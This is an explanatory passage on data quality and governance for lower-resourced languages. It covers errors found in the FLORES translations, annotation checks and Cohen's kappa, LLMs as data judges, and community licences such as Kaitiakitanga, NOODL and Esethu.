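Paying people to translate produces much cleaner data than scraping. In the Lombard audit, between 72% and 100% of the examples in the human-made collections were usable. But human translation can also go badly wrong. Speakers have found serious problems in FLORES, a benchmark of English sentences now translated into more than 200 languages. Its makers hired professional translators and separate reviewers, ran automatic checks, sent poor work back and accepted a translation only if it scored at least 90 out of 100 for quality.

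Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, had volunteer native speakers compare the translations with the English. The table shows how many sentences they corrected in each half of the benchmark.

| Language | Development half (997 sentences) | Test half (1,012 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 632 (63%) | 70 (7%) |
| Northern Sotho | 67 (7%) | 62 (6%) |
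| Xitsonga | No figure | 83 (8%) |
| isiZulu | 190 (19%) | 226 (22%) |

Some corrections were small, such as adding a missing letter, but others changed the meaning. In Hausa, the American health organisation Planned Parenthood had become "planned parents". In isiZulu, Whitehall, the London street where protesters marched, had become a white wall. A Northern Sotho sentence about a Caesarean section implied that the mother and the baby were the same person. Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that much of the Hausa was machine-translated, because its odd word choices often matched those of Google Translate. If they are right, someone was paid for human translation but submitted machine output, and the reviewers missed it.

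A later check suggests the problem is wider. Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, asked one native speaker of each of four languages to assess the first 50 sentences of the benchmark's current version. The speakers judged 34 of the Japanese sentences correct, 27 of the Asante Twi, 12 of the South Azerbaijani and one of the Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar. In one English sentence, police ask protesters to move back onto the pavement because traffic is building up. In the Jinghpaw version, people organise the houses that block the way. Japanese has plenty of data, so a shortage of resources can't fully explain the errors.

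The test was small, with fifty sentences and one reader per language, and some of the faults are debatable. Most of the South Azerbaijani sentences were marked down for spelling, often because they lacked an invisible character that keeps two letters from joining. The annotator strongly preferred to include it, but people write the language in different ways.

The readers also objected to the English sentences themselves. Jinghpaw has no accepted term for a pit stop in motor racing and no word for spring, because the region where people speak it does not have four seasons. More careful translators could have fixed the police sentence, but they would have had to invent a word for "pit stop". This problem came from the decision to give every language the same English sentences, which translators could not change. That decision also affected the results. Taguchi and colleagues found that systems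 trained on natural, well-translated Jinghpaw did poorly on FLORES and much better on a test set closer to everyday language.

The Lombard translations were accurate but unrepresentative. Every FLORES sentence in the audit was usable, but only 11% to 17% of the valid text used Eastern spellings. A reviewer who checked each sentence against the English would have passed them all. Fluent speakers can make a test set accurate without having any say in which speakers' Lombard it contains.

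### How projects can check their own data

Checking is easiest while a dataset is still being made, and it starts with the choice of sources. *Digitisation of Oral Data for NLP of Low-Resource Languages* (Chidi, Manukuza and colleagues, 2026), a playbook on African languages, recommends drawing on several kinds of text. It gives the example of a Yoruba collection of over 51,000 documents from 13 sources, including news sites, blogs and educational pages. Speakers know where to find such material and can recognise machine-translated pages.

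The next step is a pilot. Suppose a team wants annotators to flag social media posts that ask for help after a flood. The designers write a first set of instructions, and a few annotators independently label the same small batch, then meet to discuss the posts they labelled differently. Someone may point out that "we have no water" can be a plea for help or a complaint about the city council, and the team adds a rule and an example. After another round or two, the annotators start on the real data, and anyone who labelled early batches under the old rules reviews them. For speech data, a pilot also tests the equipment. Chidi and colleagues advise checking that it captures tone, which can change the meaning of a word in many African languages.

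During the main work, at least two people label some or all of the items without seeing each other's answers. *XHotpotQA* (2026), a 24-language set of questions that require combining several facts, describes a detailed version of this check. Two bilingual reviewers read each sampled item, and a third settles their disagreements. They read each question together with all its supporting text, because the same name can be translated differently in two fluent sentences, which would prevent readers from connecting them. Reviewers also sort errors by their consequences, from cosmetic ones to those that make the official answer wrong, and only cosmetic errors may stay in the corrected version.

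A more experienced speaker can then review the result. Chidi and colleagues propose that a native speaker makes the first transcription, a supervisor corrects it against the recording, and a linguist expert in the language gives final approval. Vavanagi's reviewers were people who already ran the Hula language group. Elders are an obvious choice to review old stories, place names or words that few younger people know, and someone can play them recordings if they don't read the language. But elders can also distort a dataset by "correcting" the way most people under thirty speak, which is a particular problem if the data will train a speech recogniser for young people.

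For this reason it helps to record who said or wrote each item, as far as privacy allows. Chidi and colleagues suggest noting a speaker's dialect, gender and age range. Zaghouani would also keep the original spelling next to any standardised version, with a record of the rule that connects them. If a project rewrites the Gulf Arabic *chinna* as *kinna*, for example, it loses information about pronunciation unless it keeps both.

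These recommendations can conflict. Chidi and colleagues say it is often effective to begin with one "central" dialect, and to correct inconsistent pronunciation or record the sentence again. Correcting or re-recording makes sense for a slip of the tongue, but someone has to decide whether an unexpected vowel is a slip or a regional pronunciation. An annotator from that region would know, but she may not have the authority to change the rule.

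Finally, Lignos and colleagues recommend publishing every annotator's decisions instead of only the final label. Other researchers can then see which items were difficult and settle the disagreements differently. But in a language with four literate annotators, removing their names may not hide who they are, so the project should get their permission before publishing.

A project should report everything it measures separately for each language. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) points out that the overall agreement reported for a collection can be good even if nobody measured agreement for the language with the least data.

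### Measuring agreement

Inter-annotator agreement measures how often people working independently give the same item the same label. Suppose two annotators read the same 100 posts about the flood. Each flags ten as requests for help, with five posts in common.

| | Second annotator flags the post | Second annotator does not |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator flags the post | 5 | 5 |
| First annotator does not | 5 | 85 |

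They agree on 90 of the 100 posts. But most posts are not requests for help, so two people who each flagged ten posts at random would still agree on about 82. The chance that both would flag a given post is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and the chance that both would leave it unflagged is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the largest amount possible beyond chance:

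(90 − 82) / (100 − 82) = 8 / 18 ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The kappa of 0.44 summarizes the table better than the 90% raw agreement does, because both annotators flagged only five of the 15 posts that at least one of them flagged. If each had flagged 50 posts, with 45 in common, raw agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.8.

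Even a kappa of 1 does not show that the labels are right. Two annotators who follow the same bad instruction will agree perfectly.

### When disagreement is not a mistake

Now suppose that all five posts flagged only by the first annotator come from her home region, where a certain phrase is a plea for help. The second annotator, who grew up elsewhere, reads it as an ordinary grumble about the weather. Kappa is still 0.44, the same as if he had been tired and missed five obvious requests. If the team brings in a third annotator from his region and takes a majority vote, the dataset will be tidier but will probably lose five real requests for help.

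In CommonLID, more than one person labelled 67,625 of the lines. After excluding scraps of English such as "Related Articles", Ortiz Suarez and colleagues counted 1,524 lines with conflicting labels. In 1,270 of these, or 83%, the annotators disagreed about which kind of Arabic the line was in. Often one person had chosen "Arabic" and another "Modern Standard Arabic", and both could be right. In 283 cases the choice was between Modern Standard and Egyptian Arabic, which share many words and have no sharp boundary in writing, so more effort from the annotators would not have produced one.

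Two fluent speakers from the same street may also disagree because their views differ, for example on whether a joke about a neighbouring group is offensive. Such disagreements matter a great deal for datasets of hate speech and stereotypes. Marivate argues that averaging them away as noise erases real variation in how people use a language. Zaghouani likewise wants reviewers' disagreements recorded as signs of variation.

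Some disagreements between annotators are mistakes. In CommonLID, a few participants misunderstood the instructions and marked a whole page as one language when it contained several. To tell mistakes from other disagreements, a project needs the individual labels, some information about the annotators and a conversation with them. It also needs someone with the authority to change the label scheme if the annotators turn out to be right.

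### Fluent work or power over decisions?

Several comparisons suggest that involving speakers improves data, but most test whether fluent people did the work. Evidence about power is much harder to find.

In the cleanest experiment, Lignos and colleagues trained a model to find names in seven African languages, using MasakhaNER, a dataset of news text in which speakers had marked the names. They then trained it again with automatically labelled WikiAnn sentences added, and repeated each test with ten random starting points. The extra data lowered the average F1 by 0.49 points. The drop was statistically significant for Amharic and Igbo, while the score for Yoruba rose by about one point, which just missed significance. Adding human-labelled data from the other MasakhaNER languages instead raised scores in nine of the ten languages they tested.

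The average fall of half a point is small, but more data in the right language would normally help. Bad labels are one likely reason it didn't. Even the English part of WikiAnn labels "I was glad" as a place. Another likely reason is that much of WikiAnn consists of fragments rather than news sentences. In Kinyarwanda, three quarters of the "sentences" were a single name. The experiment compares human labels with automatic ones. Masakhane's members also had a say in how MasakhaNER was made, but there is no version in which equally fluent people labelled the same articles without having a say, so the result is evidence only for the value of using fluent labellers.

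Masakhane's evaluation of its translation systems is similar. Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, which counts how many words and short runs of words a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The system for Dendi, a West African language, scored 22.3 on a test set taken from the Jehovah's Witnesses texts used for training. Nekoto and colleagues then had it translate a survey about COVID-19, and a Dendi speaker corrected the output until it was acceptable. The speaker replaced almost all of the system's wording, so the output scored only 0.27 against the corrected version.

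Some of the fall between the two scores was due to the change from religious articles to medical questions. The Dendi system was also trained on fewer than 7,000 sentence pairs. The Yoruba system's score rose from 38.6 on the standard test to 85.9 on the survey. The Igbo system was trained on a mixture of dialects and the evaluator had to settle on one, which probably lowered its score. An automatic score alone would have been of very little use to a Dendi speaker deciding whether to trust the survey.

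All of this took fluency, but Masakhane's organisation also helps explain how the evaluation happened. Eleven members volunteered, often asked relatives or friends for help, and checked 707 translations in ten days. Nekoto and colleagues knew of no earlier human evaluation of machine translation focused on lower-resourced languages. A company could have paid for the same work, so this is evidence that a network of speakers can find evaluators quickly, not that the speakers' power improved the judgements.

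*Community-Driven Crowdsourcing* (Funk, Tseng and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google trial that came closer to testing what happens when local people control the work. The task was to rate how hateful or disrespectful Wikipedia comments were. Google first used a commercial vendor, then local volunteers at its Singapore office. In Sri Lanka, it instead gave four teams of local developers a week to build their own rating apps and a month to find contributors and collect ratings. One team's app presented the comments as mushrooms that might be poisonous, and another team took its three most active contributors to see the film *Justice League*. The teams also chose how to check the ratings.

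| | Vendor | Google's office in Singapore | Sri Lankan teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings collected | 45,000 | 11,809 | 69,042 |
| Cost per rating | $0.117 | $0.909 | $0.063 |
| Accuracy on test items | No figure | No figure | 76.6% on average |

The Sri Lankan teams were clearly the cheapest, although the costs exclude Google's own technical work. Random guessing would have matched Google's expected answers between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the team. Correcting for chance, as kappa does, gives the teams scores between about 0.44 and 0.55. Google found the teams' quality acceptable, but Funk and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the vendor, so the trial can't show whether the local teams did better work than the vendor.

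The trial by Funk and colleagues suggests that control over tools and recruitment can increase the amount of data and lower its price for the buyer. But the developers had no control over the purpose, the comments or which answers counted as correct. Funk and colleagues also do not say what language the comments were in, so the trial may not have involved a lower-resourced language.

The documentation of Nafsan, a language of Vanuatu, gave speakers more control. In *Community-Led Documentation of Nafsan* (2022), Krajinović, Billington and colleagues describe how visiting linguists trained people in the village of Erakor to record and manage audio and video. Local researchers then led the work and adapted it to the community's needs. The authors, who include linguists and local researchers, report that people in Erakor collected more material than visitors had, and that it was often better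 and more varied.

This is the best evidence here that power over decisions improves data. Someone who lives in a village knows which story matters and who tells it well, and a visitor with a fixed list of sentences might never ask about either. But people in Erakor also had more time there, new training and neighbours who knew them. A visiting project that hired the same people for the same number of years might have got much of the benefit. Nobody has compared the two arrangements in otherwise identical villages.

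### Can language models do the checking?

Language models might take the place of fluent speakers, who are hard to find. Developers already use models to label data and to judge the output of other systems. The 2026 evidence on how well this works is mixed.

The best evidence for using models as raters comes from *M-GATE* (2026), in which three models and three people scored 300 items on a five-point scale. For the 100 items in low-resource languages, the average model score closely tracked the average human score (about 0.8, where 1 is perfect). The match was no weaker than for high-resource languages, and on average the models were neither harsher nor more generous than people. The models also agreed with one another more than the people did. Their Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa that handles several raters and ordered scores, was 0.82, compared with 0.69 for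 the people.

That result seriously challenges the view that judging data in lower-resourced languages always needs a speaker. However, the high agreement between models is limited evidence of accuracy, because models learn from much the same text and can share the same mistakes. Some of the human disagreement may also have been legitimate. A result for a handful of languages is also little evidence about a language with almost no text online.

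*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 papers that had appeared by November 2025, is more sceptical. It finds inconsistent results, too much trust in the models' verdicts and widespread reliance on a single model. Models often rated performance in low-resource languages too highly. Most of these papers used models that developers have since replaced with much better ones, so the error rates they report are out of date. The advice to check a judge against speakers of each language still holds, because developers can't know how fluent a newer model is in Dendi until they test it.

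A model that accurately identifies the language of a text in well-supported languages can do much worse in others. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with the much smaller GlotLID on this task. On 76 well-supported languages, GPT-5's F1 score was 91.8, close to GlotLID's 93.5, but on African languages GPT-5 scored 66.6 and GlotLID 90.6. GlotLID had an advantage because it was trained on text similar to some of the tests, and GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models. Still, a developer who tested GPT-5 only on the well-supported languages would have missed the gap.

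What a model is asked to check also matters. For *Translate-R1* (2026), Claude Opus reviewed 2,289 test items, most of them in languages with little data, and the paper reports 98.4% fidelity. The model was told to check whether each item was in the right language and script, related to the English original, and had an answer that was in the right format and seemed plausible. These checks would have caught most of the faults in Wikidata, but they would have passed a Hausa sentence about "planned parents".

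*Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), on cleaning Slovak web text, suggests a more promising division of labour. An AI agent helps run the audit, but people who know the language have to supply the rules for what counts as a fault. Once a speaker has explained how to tell Slovak from Czech, software can apply the test to millions of pages and repeat it whenever the collection changes.

Marivate argues that such speakers are now the bottleneck, because developers can produce new models and benchmarks much faster than communities can train people to judge them. Modern systems make this worse because they write whole answers. Anyone who can read Xitsonga can check whether a word is correctly labelled as a name, but judging whether medical advice in Xitsonga is accurate, polite and safe takes much more knowledge. Marivate considers models poor substitutes for qualified judges because they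 were trained on the least text in the languages that lack such judges.

Marivate draws on practical experience and selected studies, mostly about African languages, and does not measure how many qualified speakers there are or how many the field needs. Evidence from other projects supports the claim indirectly. Only 12.9% of the lines in CommonLID had more than one annotator, partly because many languages had only one volunteer. Taguchi and colleagues stopped at 50 sentences because the technical English made the work so slow.

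But auditing datasets takes far fewer people than building them. One Lombard speaker reading 100 sentences was enough to show that a collection of 8.7 million was almost worthless. Marivate also describes methods that pick the test items most likely to distinguish a good system from a bad one, so that speakers don't spend their time on the rest. If models take over routine labelling and M-GATE's results hold in more languages, a few speakers could check much more data than they do now.

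That would help with the shortage, but it could leave speakers with even less influence than annotators have now. If a model does the labelling, the categories, dialect and sources are already fixed by the time a speaker sees a sample at the end. The Slovak arrangement gives speakers more influence because they write the rules before the software applies them.

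## Who controls the dataset after it is made

Speakers who choose a dataset's sources, write its checking rules and correct every sentence can still lose control of it once it is released. Anyone with a copy can then use it within the limits set by the law and the licence, which states what users may do and on what conditions. Most dataset makers pick a ready-made licence.

### An elder tells a restricted story

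Suppose an elder agrees to let a university team record her for a speech dataset. She signs a form that allows anyone to use the recordings for any purpose. During the recording, she tells a story that, by her community's custom, only certain families may tell, and only in winter.

A speaker's *individual consent* covers her own part in a recording, such as her voice and what she says about her life. Even if she fully understands the consent form, she cannot give permission on behalf of the families responsible for a story she tells. Sharing the story requires *collective consent*, which a community gives through its own procedures, perhaps at a council meeting. The council might accept the everyday conversation in the dataset but refuse the story.

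Copyright may belong to neither the elder nor her community. In many countries, whoever arranges a recording gets rights in it. The elder may have some rights as a performer, but an old story with no known author usually has no copyright. So the university could own the recording of a story that nobody there has permission to tell.

*Stewardship* means looking after the recording, which includes storing it safely, noting which minutes contain the story and giving copies only to people who are allowed to have them. An archive can do all this well without having the authority to decide who is allowed. That decision is part of *data governance*, the rules and bodies that determine who may hold, use, license or withdraw the recording.

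With only the signed form, the team could probably publish the story lawfully. To respect the custom, the team would have to hold back those minutes and ask the community before the release.

Local Contexts, an organisation that helps Indigenous communities manage their cultural material, offers labels for such cases, including one for material that people should use only in certain seasons. The labels help archivists and researchers who want to behave well, but are not legally binding.

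### The CARE principles

The best-known general statement about governing such data is the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. They were a response to the FAIR principles, under which researchers should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR does not cover who should benefit from the data or make decisions about it.

CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. In the elder's case, *collective benefit* means the dataset should benefit her community, such as by supplying material for its school. *Authority to control* means the community decides what happens to the story. *Responsibility* means the researchers must maintain a relationship with the community, show how their use of the data benefits it, and help its members manage the data themselves. *Ethics* means weighing harms and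 benefits from the community's point of view, including harms that may appear years later.

The two sets of principles are compatible. For example, a public catalogue can list the recording so that the elder's grandchildren can find it, while restricting who can play it. But CARE is not a licence, so a project can cite it without giving up any control.

First Nations in Canada use a stricter set of principles called OCAP, for ownership, control, access and possession. *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* (2026) links OCAP to the federal government's long history of using data to surveil and exploit Indigenous communities. Possession, meaning physical control of the data, is an important addition because a community that keeps the only copy on its own server can refuse access without going to court. The Diné geneticist Krystal Tsosie argues for keeping health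 data on ancestral land for similar reasons. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports that people at Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place in New Zealand, are considering how to bring back data about their land and water and host it there.

### Te Hiku Media and the Kaitiakitanga licence

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, belongs to local tribes. Its own article, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, describes more than 30 years of work to support Māori and other Indigenous languages. Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2022 that about 2,500 people recorded 310 hours of speech in ten days when Te Hiku asked the public to read Māori sentences aloud. Te Hiku also used recordings from its archive. According to IC Magazine's *Indigenous Futures in Artificial Intelligence*, the resulting speech recogniser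 reached 92% accuracy in 2021 and outperformed those of international technology companies.

Companies wanted the recordings, and Te Hiku refused to sell them. It shares its tools under the Kaitiakitanga licence instead. A *kaitiaki* is roughly a guardian, and *kaitiakitanga* is guardianship. The licence treats Te Hiku as the data's guardian rather than its owner, and the terms vary by tool:

- Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers an online service for speech recognition and other tasks. Te Hiku may give outsiders access if their intentions fit Māori customs and values.
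- Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* covers a transcription tool. Nobody may use the tool to build Māori datasets or language models. People who upload recordings remain the guardians of them.
- The licence for Rongo, a pronunciation app, lets Te Hiku Media collect recordings only from users who choose to share them. Those users make Te Hiku the guardian of the recordings, along with their scores and progress in the app. Te Hiku may use this data to improve its own models, but only for purposes that fit the licence's values and support the language.

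None of these licences sets a price. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2023) explains that the team is small and gives priority to Indigenous communities and those who support them. Other organisations need Te Hiku's approval to use the licence itself. A New Zealand government lab has this approval and uses the licence by default for Māori cultural content, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*.

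Te Hiku rarely needs a court to enforce its licence, because it still holds the data. Users of its online service send in audio and get a transcript back, without receiving Te Hiku's recordings or model, and Te Hiku can cut off anyone who breaks the terms. A court might find it hard to decide whether someone's intentions fit Māori values, and Te Hiku reserves the right to change the licence.

Te Hiku is a northern organisation, however, and does not represent all Māori. When a Rongo user from the other end of the country shares a recording, she consents as an individual to Te Hiku becoming its guardian, and her own tribe may have no part in the decision.

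### A licence with different terms for different countries

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL), designed mainly by the lawyers Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino, is for African datasets. It starts from ordinary open terms (Tarkowski 2026, *NOODL An experiment in equitable data licensing*). Users must credit the makers and release any adapted version under the same licence. It also adds a condition that depends on where the user is.

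Under the Nwulite Obodo licence, users in developing countries, meaning any country that the World Bank does not classify as high-income, can use the data for free. Users elsewhere must first give the dataset's provider a benefit of the provider's choice, such as money, computing power, training or a share in the research. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, a summary by a Kenyan law centre that helped create the licence, adds that anyone who sends the data abroad must check where the recipient is. Users who break the terms lose their rights automatically but get them back if they fix the problem within 30 days. If a country becomes too rich to qualify, its users have five years to adjust.

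The two accounts differ on commercial use. CIPIT writes that users in developing countries may use the data commercially only in markets outside those countries. Taken literally, this would stop a Kenyan company from selling a Dholuo voice assistant in Kenya, which would defeat the purpose of the licence. Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. That reading makes more sense, but a small company might not want to risk its business on it.

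Setting the terms by national income also has odd results. When Tarkowski wrote in April 2026, China did not count as high-income, so a large AI company in Beijing owed nothing. But a Luo student in Manchester would have to agree a benefit with the provider before using recordings of her own language.

The only dataset using NOODL at that time was a collection of speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about five million speakers. People who had worked on the dataset chose the licence in a series of workshops, whereas Google's WAXAL programme and the Puno Quechua project had chosen their licences before most contributors arrived. Tarkowski's assessment is favourable overall, but the Mozilla Foundation commissioned it and Mozilla projects supported NOODL's development.

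### The Esethu Framework and the isiXhosa recordings

The South African company Lelapa AI wanted a licence that favoured African users rather than users in developing countries generally. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) presents that licence and a first dataset, ten hours of isiXhosa speech. Eight paid speakers recorded it by reading from a government magazine.

Anyone may use the recordings for research and other non-commercial purposes under a standard Creative Commons licence. Companies need a separate agreement and must pay a fee, though African companies are exempt from the fee. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if its largest shareholding is African. The contract requires the fees to fund the creation of more data in isiXhosa or another African language.

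Rajab and colleagues write that the framework keeps ownership with the language community, but the parts of the contract they publish leave decisions about future datasets to "the Parties" who signed it. In their ethics statement, they call the data's curators its stewards. The published terms give isiXhosa speakers no vote on the fee and no way to withdraw the recordings. The speakers were fluent and, according to the paper, fairly paid, but the organisations that made the dataset seem to control it.

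### The Mozilla Data Collective and ordinary open licences

The Mozilla Data Collective is a platform for sharing AI datasets under different licences. Tarkowski says it aims to let providers share data responsibly while keeping ownership and control. It hosts the Dholuo dataset under NOODL and the Puno Quechua recordings under CC0. An American company can therefore use the Quechua recordings without giving anything in return, but it owes the Dholuo providers a benefit if it uses their dataset.

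| Arrangement | Who may use the data | For what | Price | Who enforces the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Anyone | Anything | Free | Nobody, as there are no conditions |
| CC BY | Anyone | Anything, with credit | Free | The copyright holder |
| CC BY-NC-SA | Anyone | Non-commercial uses, with credit and the same licence on adaptations | Free | The copyright holder |
| Kaitiakitanga | People Te Hiku approves | Purposes that fit Māori customs and values | No set price | Te Hiku, mainly by refusing access |
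| NOODL | Anyone who meets the terms for their country | Use and adaptation, with credit and the same licence on adaptations | Free in developing countries; elsewhere, a benefit the provider chooses | The provider |
| Esethu | Researchers; companies by agreement | Research, or commercial use under a contract | Free for research and African companies; a fee for others | The organisations behind the dataset |
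| Mozilla Data Collective | Depends on the dataset | Depends on the dataset | Depends on the dataset | Mainly the provider |

Speakers do not always get to choose the licence. Okorie points out that funders of African datasets usually insist on CC0, and that many language researchers use open licences without fully understanding them.

### The case for open data

Lignos and colleagues see open data and models, together with participation, as the keys to progress for lower-resourced languages. One argument for openness is that closed data can exclude speakers, because many of the people who most want to build technology for a language speak it themselves and have no budget. Masakhane's volunteers trained their translation models on free computing power with text they could download. A 200-dollar fee would have stopped some of them, and a form asking how they intended to use the data might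 have done the same.

Researchers who speak Oshindonga and Quechua have had to start again with less data because the makers of two datasets did not release them openly. In Namibia, a participatory project produced more than 5,000 Oshindonga sentences with English translations. Rajab and colleagues report that the team could not release them because no Africa-centred licence existed that would benefit the people who created the data. Huaman and colleagues note that *Siminchik*, one of the largest collections of Quechua speech in the research literature, has never been openly available either.

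Open datasets also let speakers find mistakes. The volunteers who corrected the Hausa and isiZulu translations in FLORES did not need permission to look at them. If a company had kept that benchmark private, errors such as "planned parents" might still be in it.

Large companies make a similar argument about their models. In a discussion reported in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #73 Indigenous Peoples Languages in a Digital Age*, Meta's representative presented open models as a way for communities to adapt and control their own technology. Meta has an interest in this view, but Lelapa's work gives it some support. To test its isiXhosa recordings, Lelapa used them to adapt a speech recogniser that Meta had released, and the share of words the recogniser got wrong fell from 35.6% to 31.0%. Lelapa would have needed far more than ten hours of speech to build a recogniser from scratch.

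### The case for control

In its licences, Te Hiku recognises the value of public tools and data but argues that most Māori and other Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from them. The same permission is much more useful to a company with thousands of engineers than to a radio station in Kaitaia. Te Hiku's Peter-Lucas Jones compares data to land and warns that Indigenous people who don't control data will be landless in the digital world too.

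According to Tarkowski, the disadvantage can grow because a large company can combine an open African dataset with its own data and release a product before a local company has found the money to start. The local company then has to compete with a product made partly from its own community's recordings. Amber Craig, the Māori technologist in Hill's report, expects companies to sell Māori knowledge back to Māori.

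For a Luo farmer, though, a good voice assistant from a foreign company may be much better than none. The loss falls mainly on local developers, and on the community if it wanted a say in what the product does. Community members can reasonably disagree about whether the open release harmed them, depending on how much weight they give to having a useful product soon, a local industry later, or control over both.

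Some people support both open data and community control over it. Vukosi Marivate co-wrote the Masakhane paper in favour of open, participatory research, and later worked on both NOODL and Esethu. Omino says the communities she consulted are willing to share, but find that openness in its present form harms them. Marivate acknowledges that these governance arrangements take a lot of time and trust to set up, which slows data collection.

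Controlling a dataset seems most useful when the data is hard to replace and someone local is ready to use it. Te Hiku met both conditions. Few companies could have persuaded 2,500 people to record Māori sentences in ten days, and Te Hiku had its own developers. A company that wants ten hours of isiXhosa read aloud can hire eight speakers itself, so charging a fee gives Lelapa little bargaining power. If nobody local is ready to use a dataset, restricting it may only leave it unused.

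None of this applies to the elder's winter story. It should stay out of an open dataset because the community restricts who may hear it, whether or not a company could make money from it.

### The Lakota dispute

The Lakota Language Consortium, an outside non-profit, spent years recording Lakota elders in the United States. It copyrighted and sold a dictionary and textbooks based on what they taught it. Graham Lee Brewer reported on the resulting conflict for NBC News in 2022. Ray Taken Alive, a Lakota teacher whose grandmother was one of the elders, argued that the language, stories and songs belonged to his people however they were collected. In May 2022 the tribal council of the Standing Rock reservation voted to banish the consortium.

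The consortium's leaders replied that they had copyrighted only their own publications, not the language, which is normal for a publisher. They were probably right on the legal point, since nobody needs the consortium's permission to speak Lakota or write another dictionary. The consortium had also done a great deal of work, and books cost money to produce.

But copyright does not resolve Taken Alive's complaint. The elders had agreed to share what they knew, and their relatives then found that an outside organisation could set the terms on which Lakota schools used the results. A written agreement at the start could have given the tribe copies of all the recordings and the right to reuse them in its own schools, while letting the consortium sell its books to everyone else.

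The council exercised collective authority through its vote, but the vote came late. The council could keep the consortium off the reservation, but it could not transfer the copyright or decide for the Lakota on other reservations, some of whom may have wanted the books.

### Why licences often fail to keep control

A licence does little to protect material that is already online. Te Hiku refused to sell its recordings, but OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper, released in 2022, on audio collected from the internet, including 1,381 hours labelled as Māori. Software had identified the languages, so some of those hours may not have been Māori, but Te Hiku objected that nobody had consulted Māori people.

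A licence's conditions matter only where users need permission, and some countries allow certain kinds of copying without it. In the European Union, a 2019 directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, unless the rights holder has reserved that use. Research organisations may copy it even then. IT for Change, an Indian organisation, points out that AI companies also train on large amounts of cultural material and everyday conversation that copyright does not cover.

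Enforcement across borders is also difficult. Suppose the makers of the Dholuo dataset suspect that an American start-up has used it without agreeing a benefit. They would have to show that the start-up's recogniser learned from their recordings and not from other Dholuo recordings. They would also need an American lawyer, who could easily cost more than the benefit was worth. Tarkowski treats enforcement as an open question, and NOODL's designers hope that outreach will encourage some users to comply. Outreach may work on universities and well-known companies, which have reputations to protect, but not on a company that hides its sources.

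Dataset makers who change their minds after releasing data under a Creative Commons licence can stop distributing it, but they cannot cancel the rights of people who already have it, because the licence is irrevocable. NOODL's free licence is also irrevocable as long as users keep to the terms. Choosing NOODL gives communities bargaining power over users in rich countries, but not a general right to take their data back.

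### Removing data from a trained model

Withdrawal becomes even harder after someone has trained a model on the data. Each recording slightly changes many of the model's internal numbers, and those numbers reflect thousands of other recordings, so a developer can't remove one recording from the model by deleting a file.

Withdrawing a dataset does not change the models already trained on it. Researchers had trained models on JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses texts, before its distributor took it offline. Lignos and colleagues mention one such model, for the Ghanaian language Twi, that often filled gaps in sentences with biblical names.

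The only sure way to remove a recording's influence from a model is to retrain the model without it. This is feasible for a small model. Huaman and colleagues ran all their Puno Quechua experiments on a single graphics processor, so they could leave out one volunteer's recordings and repeat the work with fairly little computing. A company that has spent millions of dollars training a large language model is very unlikely to retrain it to remove one story.

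Researchers have tried to find methods that take less computation than retraining the whole model, an approach called "machine unlearning". Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the training data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that deleting an item requires retraining only one of them. The data must be split before training starts. Other methods adjust a finished model until it no longer produces the unwanted material, but the material may still be in the model. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues tested several such methods on language models. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. After the researchers compressed the models, a routine step that reduces the computing resources needed to run them, the figure rose to 83%.

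How much this matters depends on the model. A speech recogniser trained on the elder's recording mainly learns how sounds correspond to letters, and probably could not reproduce her story. A language model trained on the transcript might reproduce it, and a synthetic voice trained on the audio could produce new speech in her voice. A project that offers contributors a right to withdraw should therefore explain what will happen to each kind of model. It could promise to delete the recording at once, leave it out of the next version of any model it trains itself, and require licensed users to do the same, but it cannot honestly promise to remove the recording from models that strangers trained on an open copy.

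### What the 2026 proposals commit anyone to

MultiLingual's *UN Expert Mechanism Sharpens Focus on Indigenous Language Rights* reports that Indigenous leaders have demanded control over how others record, store and use their languages, which goes beyond voluntary licences. Several international organisations made proposals in 2026 that support this aim.

On 22 September UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, an American research centre, held a meeting in New York with Indigenous leaders, companies, foundations and researchers. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) describes the conclusions, which UNESCO published on 21 October. They favour "data commons", in which a community sets shared rules for accessing and using its language data. The Living Library's definition also requires the benefits to flow back to the community.

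Open Data Policy Lab's *New Commons Incubator for Indigenous Languages and Cultures* describes an incubator that will help five or six Indigenous-led projects for six months, with workshops, mentoring and advice on writing proposals. Indigenous data experts judge the applications. The application form asks for a letter of support from the applicant's institution, but a letter explaining the applicant's relationship with an Indigenous community is optional. The judges may look into that relationship in other ways, but making the letter optional is strange in a programme about community control.

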